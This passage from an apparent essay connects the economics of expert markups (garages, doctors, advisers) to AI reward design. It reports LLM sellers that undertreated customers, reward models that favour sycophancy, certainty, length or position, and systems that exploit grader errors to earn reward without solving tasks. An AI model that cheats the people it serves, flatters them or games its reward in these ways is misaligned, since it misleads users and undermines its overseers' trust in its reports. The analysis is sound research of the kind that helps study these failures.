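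When customers could verify which treatment they received, sellers told to maximise their own payoff and sellers given no objective set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, then gave it to all or nearly all customers. Sellers told to care about fairness undertreated about half of the customers with a major fault. Only sellers told to maximise the total payoff posted equal markups, and they intended to treat every customer correctly.

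That last result fits the tie-breaking assumption, but hardly tests it, since a seller with that instruction isn't indifferent at all. Undertreating a major fault saves 4 in costs and destroys a repair worth 10, so it lowers the total by 6. A better test came from a second experiment, in which Claude sold to real people, with instructions to maximise the seller's payoff. In one version, Erlei added 300 records from an earlier market between people to the model's prompt, each showing the prices a customer had seen and the seller she had picked. (Erlei calls this training, but it changed only the text that the model read and not its parameters.)

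With those records in its prompt, the model posted prices of 4 and 8, which Kerschbamer and colleagues had also used to test their students. It then gave every customer the cheap treatment, so all those with a major fault were left with a broken car, and the seller gained nothing. Among the students, 10 or 24 per cent of such customers were left with a broken car. Always choosing the cheap treatment at 4 and 8 is the inequality-loving pattern, which only two of the 53 students showed, though a purely selfish seller might also do it.

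Models told to maximise their payoff always picked the cheap treatment when both treatments paid the same, although the instruction left the choice open. One possible explanation is that a model playing a selfish seller tends to keep costs down even when doing so doesn't raise its payoff. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. In the markets between models, the prompt included a reminder that sellers had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem and a request to find a strategy. Sellers "without an objective" received the same wording, so their behaviour doesn't quite show how the model behaves when left alone.

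Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to repeat the markets between models, with 50 one-off markets for each combination of instruction and rules. With verifiability, their results were almost the opposite of what one would expect from the markups.

| Instruction to the seller | Average prices | Seller's markups | Treatment | Customers who came |
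|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | Widespread cheating | None |
| No objective | 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | Widespread cheating | All |
| Care only about fairness | 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | Almost always right | None |
| Maximise the total payoff | 2 and 3 | 0 and −3 | Almost always right | All |

The sellers in the first row had equal markups and still cheated. Those in the last row lost 3 on every expensive treatment and nothing on a cheap one, yet they gave the expensive one to customers who needed it. So the change in instructions outweighed a markup difference of 3, whereas among the students a difference of 1 was enough to make most sellers undertreat.

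The second row is limited evidence about ties because sellers without an objective had posted prices that earned them more on the cheap treatment. They may have chosen it only for the higher profit. The average prices of Claude's sellers without an objective also favored the cheap treatment. These markets therefore provide little evidence of what either model does at equal markups when no instruction mentions payoffs, which is the condition closest to the tie-breaking assumption.

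Erlei and Meub also let groups of eight models trade for 16 rounds, with 15 groups for each instruction. Competition lowered prices but did not produce equal markups. When customers could not recognise individual sellers, sellers given no objective undertreated every customer with a major fault, and those told to maximise their own payoff undertreated 97 per cent. Sellers told to maximise the total payoff undertreated 3 per cent, and those told to be fair undertreated less than 1 per cent. Under similar rules, the students in 2011 had undertreated 53 per cent, an intermediate rate that one would expect from a group with mixed motives. The models told to be fair often overtreated, however, much as the inequality-averse students had.

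Both models are now well behind the strongest, and even these two differ from each other. Erlei also warns that small changes of wording could shift the prices Claude posted, although its choice of treatment was mostly stable. The exact prices are therefore best treated as specific to these models and prompts. The effect of the instruction is better supported, because it was very large and appeared with both models.

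### What the customers went by

Equal markups can work in a market only if customers notice them and trust the seller who posts them. With verifiability, none of Claude's customers bought from any seller, even those who had posted equal markups and meant to be honest. Erlei concludes that the customers did not expect an indifferent seller to treat them well. This is the pessimistic belief from the last section, and it was correct about most sellers in these markets, though not all.

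GPT-5.1's customers avoided the equal-markup sellers, who charged 5 and 9, although honest treatment would have left them with 3 on average. They all went to sellers charging 4 and 7, who earn more on the cheap treatment. A customer who always gets that treatment averages 1, less than the 1.6 for staying out. Erlei and Meub suggest in their conclusion that customers avoided equal markups out of distrust. Distrust can't explain the whole pattern, since the same customers went to sellers who had an obvious reason to cheat. A preference for low prices explains all four rows of the table.

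In the 16-round markets, customers started buying once prices had fallen far enough, and they kept buying even though sellers kept undertreating them. The low prices gave them some protection, because at a price of 3 even a customer who always gets the cheap treatment does slightly better than one who stays out of the market.

People took more notice of the markups but didn't benefit from doing so. Judging by their reported earnings, about half of Erlei's human customers bought from Claude when it charged 4 and 7. About two thirds did when it charged 4 and 8, which made the markups equal, and the same share bought from human sellers. Raising the higher price attracted customers, which makes sense only if they took the equal markups as a sign of honesty. But Claude gave everybody the cheap treatment at 4 in both cases, so the equal markups led more people to accept a bad bargain that earned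 them 1 on average either way.

Customers would have done better to trust a human seller. The human sellers in Erlei's study, 300 Americans recruited online, posted prices close to equal markups much more often than Claude did, and only about 30 per cent of them planned to cheat any of their four customers. These results also make the 2011 students, who almost never posted equal markups, look less typical. The online sellers competed with one another, played only once under each set of rules, and had passed a comprehension test that excluded around 60 per cent of participants across the study. Any of these could explain why they priced differently from the students.

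### When customers can see the motive

In the last part of Erlei's study, human sellers could delegate their decisions to Claude and, in some versions, choose its instruction. Most sellers delegated. The two most popular instructions were to maximise the seller's own payoff and to maximise the total payoff, and about a fifth of those who delegated chose fairness.

One group of customers saw only the prices and whether a model was in charge, while another also saw the model's instruction. With verifiability, 49 per cent of the first group went to a model maximising the seller's payoff, compared with 14 per cent of the second. The share who went to a model maximising the total payoff was 15 per cent in the first group and 44 per cent in the second. When customers could see the instruction, more of them came to the market (83 per cent compared with 68), and both sellers and customers earned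 more.

The prices in this part were nearly the same for every instruction. The selfish version of the model charged 4 and 7, and the other two charged 4 and 8. But a selfish version that had read the records of human trade also charged 4 and 8, and it undertreated every customer with a major fault. A customer therefore could not have told from the prices alone whether the seller would treat her properly. When equal markups make the seller financially indifferent, its choice depends on the motives or instructions it already has. Similarly, if an AI system receives the same reward for every answer, its answer depends on the tendencies it had before.

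## What do equal markups leave unsolved?

The garage model assumes that the mechanic inspects the car and learns which part has failed before he decides what to sell. Equal markups affect only that decision, so they don't reward him for inspecting the car. They also cover only the repairs on the price list, and he may have other ways of making money.

### An expert who would rather not look

In the laboratory example, the costs are 2 and 6 and the equal-markup prices are 3 and 7, so the expert makes 1 whatever he sells. Suppose that finding the fault takes time he values at 0.10, and that the customer can't tell whether he has looked. He then keeps 0.90 if he inspects the car and 1 if he doesn't.

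So he skips the inspection and guesses. The better guess for the customer is the expensive treatment, which leaves her with 3, while a proper diagnosis would have left her with 5 on average. Skipping the inspection saves him 0.10 and loses her 2, and her loss would be the same if the inspection cost him only 0.01.

Changing the markups doesn't make inspection worthwhile. An expert who inspects every car and sells the repair it needs earns a weighted average of the two markups, minus the cost of inspecting. That average can't exceed the larger markup, which he could earn by always selling that repair without inspecting. Inspecting therefore earns him less, by exactly the cost of inspection when the markups are equal and by more when they aren't. A separate diagnosis fee doesn't help either, because he collects it whether or not he inspects the car.

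The tie-breaking assumption doesn't help here because the expert isn't indifferent. When diagnosis was free, slight guilt was enough to make him honest, but now his concern for the customer has to outweigh the cost of inspecting. An inspection is worth 2 to her, so he must value her gains at 5 per cent or more of his own if it costs him 0.10, and at 50 per cent or more if it costs him 1.

### Paying by results

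Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2009), in *Experts vs. discounters*, show that the market works well if customers can observe and verify the diagnosis itself. If they can't, the expert's pay has to depend on whether the treatment worked. In the model he promises compensation *t* if the treatment he recommended turns out to be insufficient. Write *e* for the cost of diagnosis, m₁ and m₂ for the markups on the cheap and the expensive treatment, and *h* for the chance of a major fault. Diagnosing honestly must then pay at least as well as two kinds of guessing:

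- always selling the expensive treatment, which requires m₁ − m₂ ≥ e/(1 − h);
- always selling the cheap one, which requires t ≥ m₁ − m₂ + e/h.

The upper condition rules out equal markups if diagnosis costs anything. Compensation alone would push the expert towards the expensive treatment, which never fails, so the cheap treatment has to earn him more. With an inspection cost of 0.10 and equally likely faults, it must earn at least 0.20 more, and the compensation must be at least 0.40. Suppose he charges 2.30 and 6 and promises compensation of 1. On average, he then makes 0.05 per customer if he inspects, makes nothing if he sells everybody the expensive treatment, and loses 0.20 if he sells everybody the cheap one. Scoring rules can reward effort for the same reason, since their rewards also depend on what turns out to be true.

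Prices like these let customers get an expert's advice and then buy the treatment elsewhere. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts compete with discounters, who sell both treatments at cost but can't diagnose. If an inspection costs 0.50, the expert needs a markup of at least 1 on the cheap treatment, so he charges 3 where a discounter charges 2. A customer who learns that the cheap treatment is enough can then buy it from a discounter. If the extra trip costs her less than 1, an expert who always diagnoses can't keep her as a customer, and he stops giving advice.

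In another equilibrium, experts keep their customers by being a little unreliable. If the trip costs 0.80, the experts inspect eight cars in nine and recommend the cheap treatment for the ninth without inspecting it. A customer who is told to get the cheap treatment faces a 10 per cent chance that the advice is wrong, so the compensation of 2 is worth 0.20 to her. Staying also saves her the 0.80 trip, and together these exactly offset the extra 1 on the price. Some customers get the wrong treatment because customers would take wholly reliable advice elsewhere.

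The paper's remedy is a diagnosis fee that the expert waives if the customer buys from him. In this example, a fee of 0.20 would be enough. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that such contracts are common in car and computer repair.

### When nobody can prove that the treatment failed

Compensation works only if the parties can establish that the treatment failed, which may be difficult for a patient whose back still hurts. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) studies experts whose diagnostic effort is costly and unseen, and whose customers can get several opinions. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain, the model depends on assuming that a contract can't refer to the success of the service. Otherwise, suitable prices and a warranty would solve the problem. In the model, the customer's freedom to ask another expert disciplines the experts instead.

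Here is a much simpler case than theirs. A driver asks one garage for a diagnosis and buys from it only if a second garage, which always inspects properly, agrees. If the first garage inspects too, it gets every sale. If it guesses, the second garage contradicts it half the time. With a markup of 1 and an inspection cost of 0.10, inspecting earns 0.90 and guessing earns 0.50, so the first garage inspects. But if competition lowers the markup to 0.15, inspecting earns 0.05 and guessing earns 0.075, so it guesses.

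Pesendorfer and Wolinsky find such a tension between price competition and effort. Their market falls short of even the best outcome possible when effort is hidden, and a price control that limits competition improves the outcome. This is a problem for equal-markup pricing because, in the garage model, competition pushed the markups towards zero and passed the gains to customers, which was harmless only because the diagnosis was free.

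### Students who had to pay for a diagnosis

People are more diligent than the theory predicts, though less diligent than they should be. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 576 students traded for 24 rounds. The cheap treatment cost the expert 20 and always sold for 60. The expensive one cost 60 and sold for 80, 100 or 120, so at 100 the markups were equal, at 40 each. The major problem affected 40 per cent of customers, and an expert who undertreated a customer had to pay them 50.

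In one version, 92 experts chose how accurate a diagnosis to buy. A signal that was right half the time was free, one that was right 80 per cent of the time cost 3.6, and a perfect one cost 10. Buying the perfect signal was best for the expert and customer combined, since it saved an average of 24 in unneeded expensive treatments. But at equal markups, a selfish expert does best to buy nothing and sell everybody the expensive treatment, which earns 40 with no risk of a penalty. According to the model, only experts who value the customer's gains at 42 per cent of their own or more would pay for a diagnosis at those prices. In a separate test, the experts valued the other person's gains at an average of 17 per cent of their own when they were behind that person and 33 per cent when they were ahead.

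Across all prices, only 18 per cent of choices were for the free signal, and 14 per cent were for the perfect one. The median choice was the signal with 80 per cent accuracy. So most experts did some work that they should have skipped under the model, and most did too little. Those who cared more about people better off than themselves spent more, as predicted. Spending fell gradually by about 1 over the 24 rounds.

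The price lists made surprisingly little difference to diagnostic effort. When customers had no insurance, experts spent an average of about 3.7 on diagnosis at equal markups, 3.9 when the cheap treatment earned more and 4.2 when the expensive one did. Only the second increase over equal markups is statistically significant, and it contradicts the model, which predicts the least effort when the expensive treatment earns more. The experiment is also not a pure test of equal pay, because the penalty of 50 gave anyone who meant to sell the cheap treatment a reason to check first.

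In the other versions, experts received a diagnosis automatically and only had to decide whether to follow it. They did so about 12 percentage points more often when the cheap treatment had the larger markup than when the markups were equal. The direction of this difference fits Dulleck and Kerschbamer's formula. Equal markups are no longer the most reliable prices once the expert has to pay for undertreatment.

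Insurance weakened the motive to look. When an insurer paid the bill, the share of choices for the free signal rose from 16 to 21 per cent. An insured customer gains nothing from getting the cheaper treatment, so even an expert who likes her has less reason to find out whether it would do. (The market as a whole still did better with insurance, because more customers were willing to trade.)

### Profit that isn't on the price list

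Emons related his mechanic's prices to the equal compensation principle, which applies to any job with several tasks. The standard analysis is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991).

Suppose a worker finds an hour of one task as tiring as an hour of another. The first pays him w₁ for each hour's worth of results and the second pays w₂. He gives his next hour to whichever pays more, so if w₁ is slightly larger, he spends no time on the second task. An employer who wants both done must set w₁ equal to w₂. If nobody can measure the results of the second task, the employer can't pay for them, so w₂ is zero and w₁ must be zero too. The employer is then better off paying a fixed wage and relying on whatever work the worker is willing to do without incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom see it as an advantage of their model that it can explain fixed wages even where good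 measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

Equalising an expert's markups on only some options moves the distortion to the others. Suppose a doctor has time for one more thing in an appointment. She earns 8 for prescribing drug A, 20 for prescribing drug B, 15 for ordering a scan, and nothing for talking about diet. If she chooses by income, every patient gets drug B. If a regulator cuts the margin on B to 8, she has no financial reason to prefer either drug, but she orders scans instead. If the regulator cuts the margin on scans to 8 as well, a patient who only needs advice still leaves with a drug or a scan. For prices to be neutral, the doctor would have to earn the same from every course of action, including doing nothing.

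Paying the doctor a fixed sum per patient equalises her income but not her markups, because treatment takes time and materials, so every extra service lowers her profit. In laboratory experiments that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, medical students who chose how much treatment to give tended to give too much when paid a fee for each service and too little when paid a fixed sum per patient. Practising physicians also provided more when paid per service than when paid a fixed sum.

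In a further experiment, some participants earned a bonus for good health outcomes on top of their fees but still overtreated heavily. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer find this unsurprising, because unneeded treatment in that experiment cost the patient money but didn't harm her health. The bonus rewarded only health outcomes, the part of good care that the experimenters measured, so overtreating didn't reduce it.

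### Evidence from medical practice

Evidence from real medical payments is consistent with this. *Verifiability in Markets for Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009) cites Gruber and colleagues (1999) for the findings on caesarean births and Iizuka (2007) for those on Japanese prescriptions, and notes that doctors in Japan often sell the drugs they prescribe. Other researchers found that the number of cervical smear tests and related treatments rises with the fee.

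The most telling American result comes from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) found that doctors supply more care when Medicare pays more for it, especially where they have a lot of discretion. We would expect this if payment matters most when the diagnosis leaves room for choice.

Dulleck and colleagues complain that some of these studies document unneeded treatment without exploring its causes, while others examine one influence, such as the gap between two fees, without controlling for the rest. A more important limit here is that the studies count treatments, not lies. A doctor who has never misdescribed a patient's condition might still choose the better-paid treatment in every close call, and over thousands of births this would produce the same statistics as outright dishonesty by a few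 colleagues. A rise in treatment also doesn't prove that the extra treatment was unnecessary, since the old fee may have been so low that doctors were doing too little.

A comparison of Swiss patients with different medical knowledge gives more direct evidence about diagnosis than comparisons based on what doctors earn. The average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations. Surgeons may find it harder to recommend a needless operation to someone who can question it. But doctors' families may also be healthier or more wary of surgery, so even this difference isn't clear evidence of misdiagnosis.

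### Taking the sale away from the adviser

If the profit margin on a drug distorts what doctors prescribe, one solution is to have doctors prescribe and let only pharmacists sell. In their 2006 survey, Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider this a good solution for drugs because combining the two jobs saves little there, unlike in car repair or surgery.

Greiner and colleagues (2017) tested separating diagnosis from treatment in a laboratory experiment, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe. In one version, the same "physician" recommended a treatment and received the price for it. In the other, one physician diagnosed and recommended while another provided the treatment. Separation lowered prices and cut overtreatment by 26 per cent, but it raised undertreatment by 19 per cent. Efficiency rose by 5 per cent overall, which was not statistically significant.

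An adviser who sells nothing is in much the same position as an expert with equal markups. He earns the same whatever he recommends, so he has no financial reason to look carefully. Bester and Dahm (2018) show that separating diagnosis from treatment can still lead the adviser to make the effort, if the customer's payments to the two experts depend on how the treatment turned out.

In their model, only the customer learns whether the cheap treatment worked, and she could lie about it to get money back. Suppose, using invented figures, that she pays 5 in total for the cheap treatment whatever she reports. If she reports success, the diagnostician gets 3 and the expert who treated her gets 2. If she reports failure, the diagnostician gets 1 and the treating expert gets 4. She gains nothing from a false report, while the diagnostician loses 2 if his advice was bad. This is impossible with a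 single expert, because any money he lost for bad advice would have to go back to the customer. Another approach is to pay for the inspection separately from the finding, provided somebody can check the inspection.

All of this assumes that the seller doesn't pay the adviser, either secretly or through an open commission. Sellers often pay financial advisers this way. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in India in which researchers sent people to ask insurance agents about life insurance. The agents commonly recommended products that raised their commissions, and in one part of the study they recommended a suitable product as little as 5 per cent of the time. A commission affects advice in the same way as a markup, but it need not appear on any price list the customer sees.

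## What corresponds to a markup when an AI system is trained?

In training, the counterpart of a markup is the part of the expected reward that depends on which answer the system gives, not on whether the answer is right. For example, the system that summarises contracts for a hurried grader might earn 0.4 more on average for "nothing to worry about" than for "there is a problem on page 212", whatever the contract contains. That 0.4 corresponds to the extra profit on a cooler.

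Suppose each contract is either fine or flawed, and the system has worked out which before it answers "fine" or "flawed". Its average reward for answer *a* when the truth is *s* then splits into three parts:

R(a, s) = m(a) + b·[1 if a is right, 0 if not] + k(s)

Here m(a) is the markup on the answer, *b* is a premium for being right, and k(s) is how generous the grader is with that kind of contract in general. The system can't choose the contract, so k(s) doesn't affect its choice. Honesty is a best choice for both kinds of contract if the two markups differ by no more than *b*. The condition for the mechanic was the same, with guilt *g* in place of *b*.

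A *flat reward* is easy to confuse with a *correctness reward*. A flat reward gives every answer the same score, so the markups are equal and *b* is zero. A correctness reward gives every correct answer the same score and wrong answers a lower one, so the markups are equal but *b* is positive. For example, a program that gives 1 point for the right answer to a sum, whether that answer is 7 or 12, uses a correctness reward. Equal-markup prices correspond to the flat reward, because the garage earns the same from a cooler whether or not it is needed.

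### The same reward for every answer

Many training methods penalise a system for moving away from its *reference model*, the model as it stood before reward training. They aim to maximise the average reward minus β times the distance from the reference model, where β sets the weight of the penalty. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the trained model gives answer *y* with probability π(y) and the reference model gives it with probability π₀(y), the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

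With a flat reward, the average reward is the same whatever the model does. Training can only reduce the penalty, which is smallest when the model matches its reference, so the best model is the unchanged reference model. Raising the reward for every answer by 10 would make no difference.

When rewards differ, the best model trades reward against penalty, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't help. This means that R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer, which rearranges to

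π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer 70 per cent of the time and a flattering one 30 per cent of the time, and the flattering answer earns a bonus of 0.1. With β = 0.05, the bonus multiplies the weight of the flattering answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. The weights become 0.7 for the honest answer and 2.22 for the flattering one, so the trained model gives the honest answer 24 per cent of the time. The table shows other cases.

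| Bonus for flattery | Honest answers, β = 0.05 | Honest answers, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 46% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.01% |

A small markup does only a little harm when training includes a penalty, whereas in the garage it decided every sale. The weaker the penalty, the closer training comes to that sudden switch.

The top row also shows that under a flat reward the model still flatters 30 per cent of the time, because nothing in the reward discourages it. In training, the reference model takes the place of the tie-breaking assumption, so a flat reward produces a system exactly as honest as the reference model, whose honesty developers can measure before they start.

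The formula treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. If the reward is the same for every answer to a medical question but favours flattery in answers about poetry, training on the poetry questions could still change the medical answers. The formula also describes the result of perfect training, which real algorithms only approximate.

### What training learns from a tie

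Some methods compare answers with one another. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers often use to train reasoning, the system gives several answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all the answers earn 0.6, every difference is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that such a group contributes nothing to the update.

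A flat reward produces a tie on every question, so the algorithm learns nothing from it. *ExTra* (2026) points out that if the training also includes a penalty for leaving the reference model, only the penalty has any effect. If the model had drifted from the reference, the penalty would pull it back. Without the penalty, the model stays as it is.

Correctness rewards also produce ties whenever the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, so a system that never gives the right answer to a question can't learn it this way, even from a perfect grader.

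Standard GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small markup can affect training about as much as a large one when nothing else separates the answers. Suppose seven of ten answers are honest and earn 0, and three are flattering and earn 0.1. The average is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.046, so the honest answers score −0.65 and the flattering ones 1.53. If the flattering answers earned 0.001 instead, the average and standard deviation would shrink in proportion, and the scores would be almost exactly the same. Some versions of GRPO omit the division, so a smaller markup has a smaller effect.

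### The same reward for every correct answer

A correctness reward gives the system a reason to be right, so it seems like the better design, but it needs a grader who can tell which answers are right. A grader who makes mistakes can unintentionally reintroduce markups.

In this invented example, an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The AI system therefore gets a higher average reward by misreporting whenever the grader would accept the wrong answer more often than the right one.

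| | Grader accepts "fine" | Grader accepts "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| The contract is fine | 95% | 20% |
| The contract is flawed | 70% | 60% |

If half the contracts are flawed, this grader accepts 77.5 per cent of right answers and 45 per cent of wrong ones. Right answers earn more on average only because they earn much more when the contract is sound. When it is flawed, "fine" earns 0.70 and "flawed" earns 0.60. This gap is the same 0.1 as in the flattery example, so with β = 0.05, a model that initially reported 70 per cent of the flaws it found would end up reporting 24 per cent.

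In the notation above, the premium for being right is 0.325, but the markup on "fine" is 0.425 higher than the markup on "flawed". A grader who accepted 77.5 per cent of right answers and 45 per cent of wrong ones for both kinds of contract would make just as many mistakes overall, but the markups would be equal, and the same model would end up reporting more than 99 per cent of the flaws. A grader's average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the reward favours honesty, so one has to look at each kind of case separately.

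In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for GRPO without a penalty. It depends on the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. The model moves towards right answers if this difference is positive, drifts if it is zero, and moves towards wrong answers if it is negative. They tested this by training a small language model to write Python code and deliberately corrupting the rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

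Their model also predicts that errors only slow learning and don't change where it ends, as long as the difference is positive. This seems too optimistic, because *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that random errors can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited or when there is a penalty for leaving the reference model. The exponential formula leads us to expect the effect under a penalty, since a smaller premium for being right moves the model less far from the reference.

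Gupta and Joshi mainly conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors shrink the extra reward for being right. Errors tied to something the system can choose to write, such as a particular word or opening phrase, act as markups. A system that finds such a word or phrase can earn reward without solving the problem. In some of the studies they review, accuracy collapsed after systems did this.

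### Graders that favour agreement

The grader in training is often a *reward model*, a model that has learned from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. If people like to hear that they are right, the reward model can learn a markup on agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured that markup directly in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had a language model write 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than those that corrected the mistake.

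They also checked whether these gaps predict behaviour. For each question, they drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where agreement earned the higher reward, and less likely on questions where correction did. This test selects among finished answers without changing any parameters, so it isn't quite a test of training, but it does link the behaviour to the markup on individual questions.

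A reward model might reasonably side with the user if it doesn't know the answer, so Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the five reward models they tested sided with it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", which amounts to a markup on sounding certain. Fein and colleagues didn't train any systems on these rewards, so they measured the size of the incentive but not its effect on a trained system.

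In some reward models, the markup is an explicit number. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward that is a weighted sum of scores for separate qualities of an answer. The researchers fitted the weights to choices that Gemma, a Google model, made when guided by the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The constitution discourages flattery, but the fitted weight on flattery was positive. Explicit weights can be corrected directly, and the researchers also fitted a version in which bad qualities can't have positive weights.

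### Graders that favour a position

Fein and colleagues also changed the position of the right answer in lists of options. The reward models' accuracy varied with that position by 2 to 28 percentage points. Four of the five models favoured the first option over the last, and the fifth, which is older, favoured the last. A system that has to pick from such a list could earn more reward by choosing the favoured position more often, whatever the question.

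Position bias is not always a markup. Language models often judge which of two complete answers is better, and many are sensitive to which one they read first. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude-Haiku-4.5, an Anthropic model, changed its verdict when the order changed in 908 comparisons of summaries, and in 794 of these it favoured whichever summary came second. But the system that wrote the summary doesn't decide where it appears. If the trainer shuffles the order, the bias adds noise to the reward that the system can't exploit.

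Correcting for a judge's bias in advance is harder because the bias can change direction. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used different questions, found that the same model favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 cases.

### Equalising the reward

A trainer who knows the markup can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model agree with mistakes more often than its reference model does. In the simple example of flattery, the penalty equals the bonus, 0.1, and raises the honest share from 24 per cent back to 70. It doesn't raise the share above 70 per cent, because it is meant only to keep flattery from increasing. The trainer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a mistake, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a system might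 learn to exploit the detector's errors. They prove their result mathematically but don't test the penalty in training.

The correction is difficult to get right. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, and developers have tried to train this out of newer ones. Fein and colleagues compared short and long versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The oldest of the five reward models they tested scored the correct solution higher than a wrong one 50 per cent of the time when the correct solution was short and 84 per cent when it was long. The other four did worse with the long version, and one dropped from 81 to 56 per cent. In trying to remove the markup on length, the developers of these four seem to have introduced one on brevity.

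Removing one markup can also leave the others with more influence, as happened with the doctor who turned from drugs to scans once the drugs all paid the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise argues that correcting a single bias in a reward model redirects the pressure of training towards other biases.

### Paying for AI by the token

AI services also have literal price lists. Companies that run language models usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text that may be a whole word or part of one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives the provider a reason to misreport the tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, and the customer doesn't see which tokens the model produced. If a model writes "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can claim that it wrote "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and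 charge for four tokens instead of two.

Overcharging of this kind is pure profit, because the computation costs the provider the same whatever it reports. Competition may make overcharging worse, because a dishonest provider can attract customers by advertising a lower price per token and make up the difference by reporting more tokens.

Requiring providers to disclose how likely each token was would help customers challenge an implausible split. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard in general, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding it. Using a simple shortcut, the provider could add up to 11.2 per cent to the bill for a small Llama model without reporting anything implausible. That figure is for settings that let the model use fairly unlikely tokens, and it dropped to 1.8 or 0.28 per cent with stricter settings.

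The incentive disappears only if every way of splitting the same text costs the customer the same, as with the garage's single price for both treatments. If the bill is the sum of the prices of individual tokens, each token must therefore cost as much as its characters do separately. For example, single characters are tokens too, so the provider could always report "Dam" as "D", "a" and "m", and "Dam" must cost the same as those three together. If all characters have the same price, the provider must charge by the character. At 1 per character, "Damascus" always costs 8, whereas at 4 per token it costs 8 or 16, depending on whether the provider reports two tokens or four.

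The provider is then indifferent among reports, though it may slightly prefer the true one, because a false one takes some effort to construct. Its profit now varies from text to text, however, because its costs still depend on the number of tokens. When Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated the change for the Llama model, the provider still made a profit on 92 to 94 per cent of responses. The losses came from texts with few characters per token, such as many in languages other than English.

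When a provider charges by the character, it earns the same amount for a given text however it reports the tokens, so it would gain nothing by splitting "Damascus" into four tokens. But as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, a provider can still earn more by making its model wordier, for example if the model follows the name of the city with three paragraphs on its history.

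## How does a proper scoring rule reward an honest report?

A correctness reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. A system that is 70 per cent sure a contract is fine can answer only "fine" or "flawed", so it cannot express its doubt. Under a scoring rule, the system reports the 70 per cent, and its reward depends on that report and on whether the contract is actually fine. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definitions. A rule is *proper* if no other report has a higher expected reward than reporting one's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected reward.

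### Two rules that work and one that doesn't

The best-known scoring rule is quadratic. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the reported probability. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed the rule in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, and people often call the penalty the Brier score.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 per cent chance of rain. If he reports 70 per cent, he is off by 0.3 when it rains and by 0.7 when it doesn't, so his expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he reports 100 per cent, he pays nothing when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, so his expected penalty is 0.30. For any belief *q* and report *r*, the expected penalty is

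q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The first term on the right comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the weather, and no report can change it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *r* equals *q*.

The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. This score is never above zero, so it is easier to treat as a penalty. After a forecast of 70 per cent, the penalty is 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry. Misreporting raises the expected penalty by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief and report, the same measure that training methods use for a model's distance from its reference model. A forecaster who reports 100 per cent and is wrong incurs an infinite penalty.

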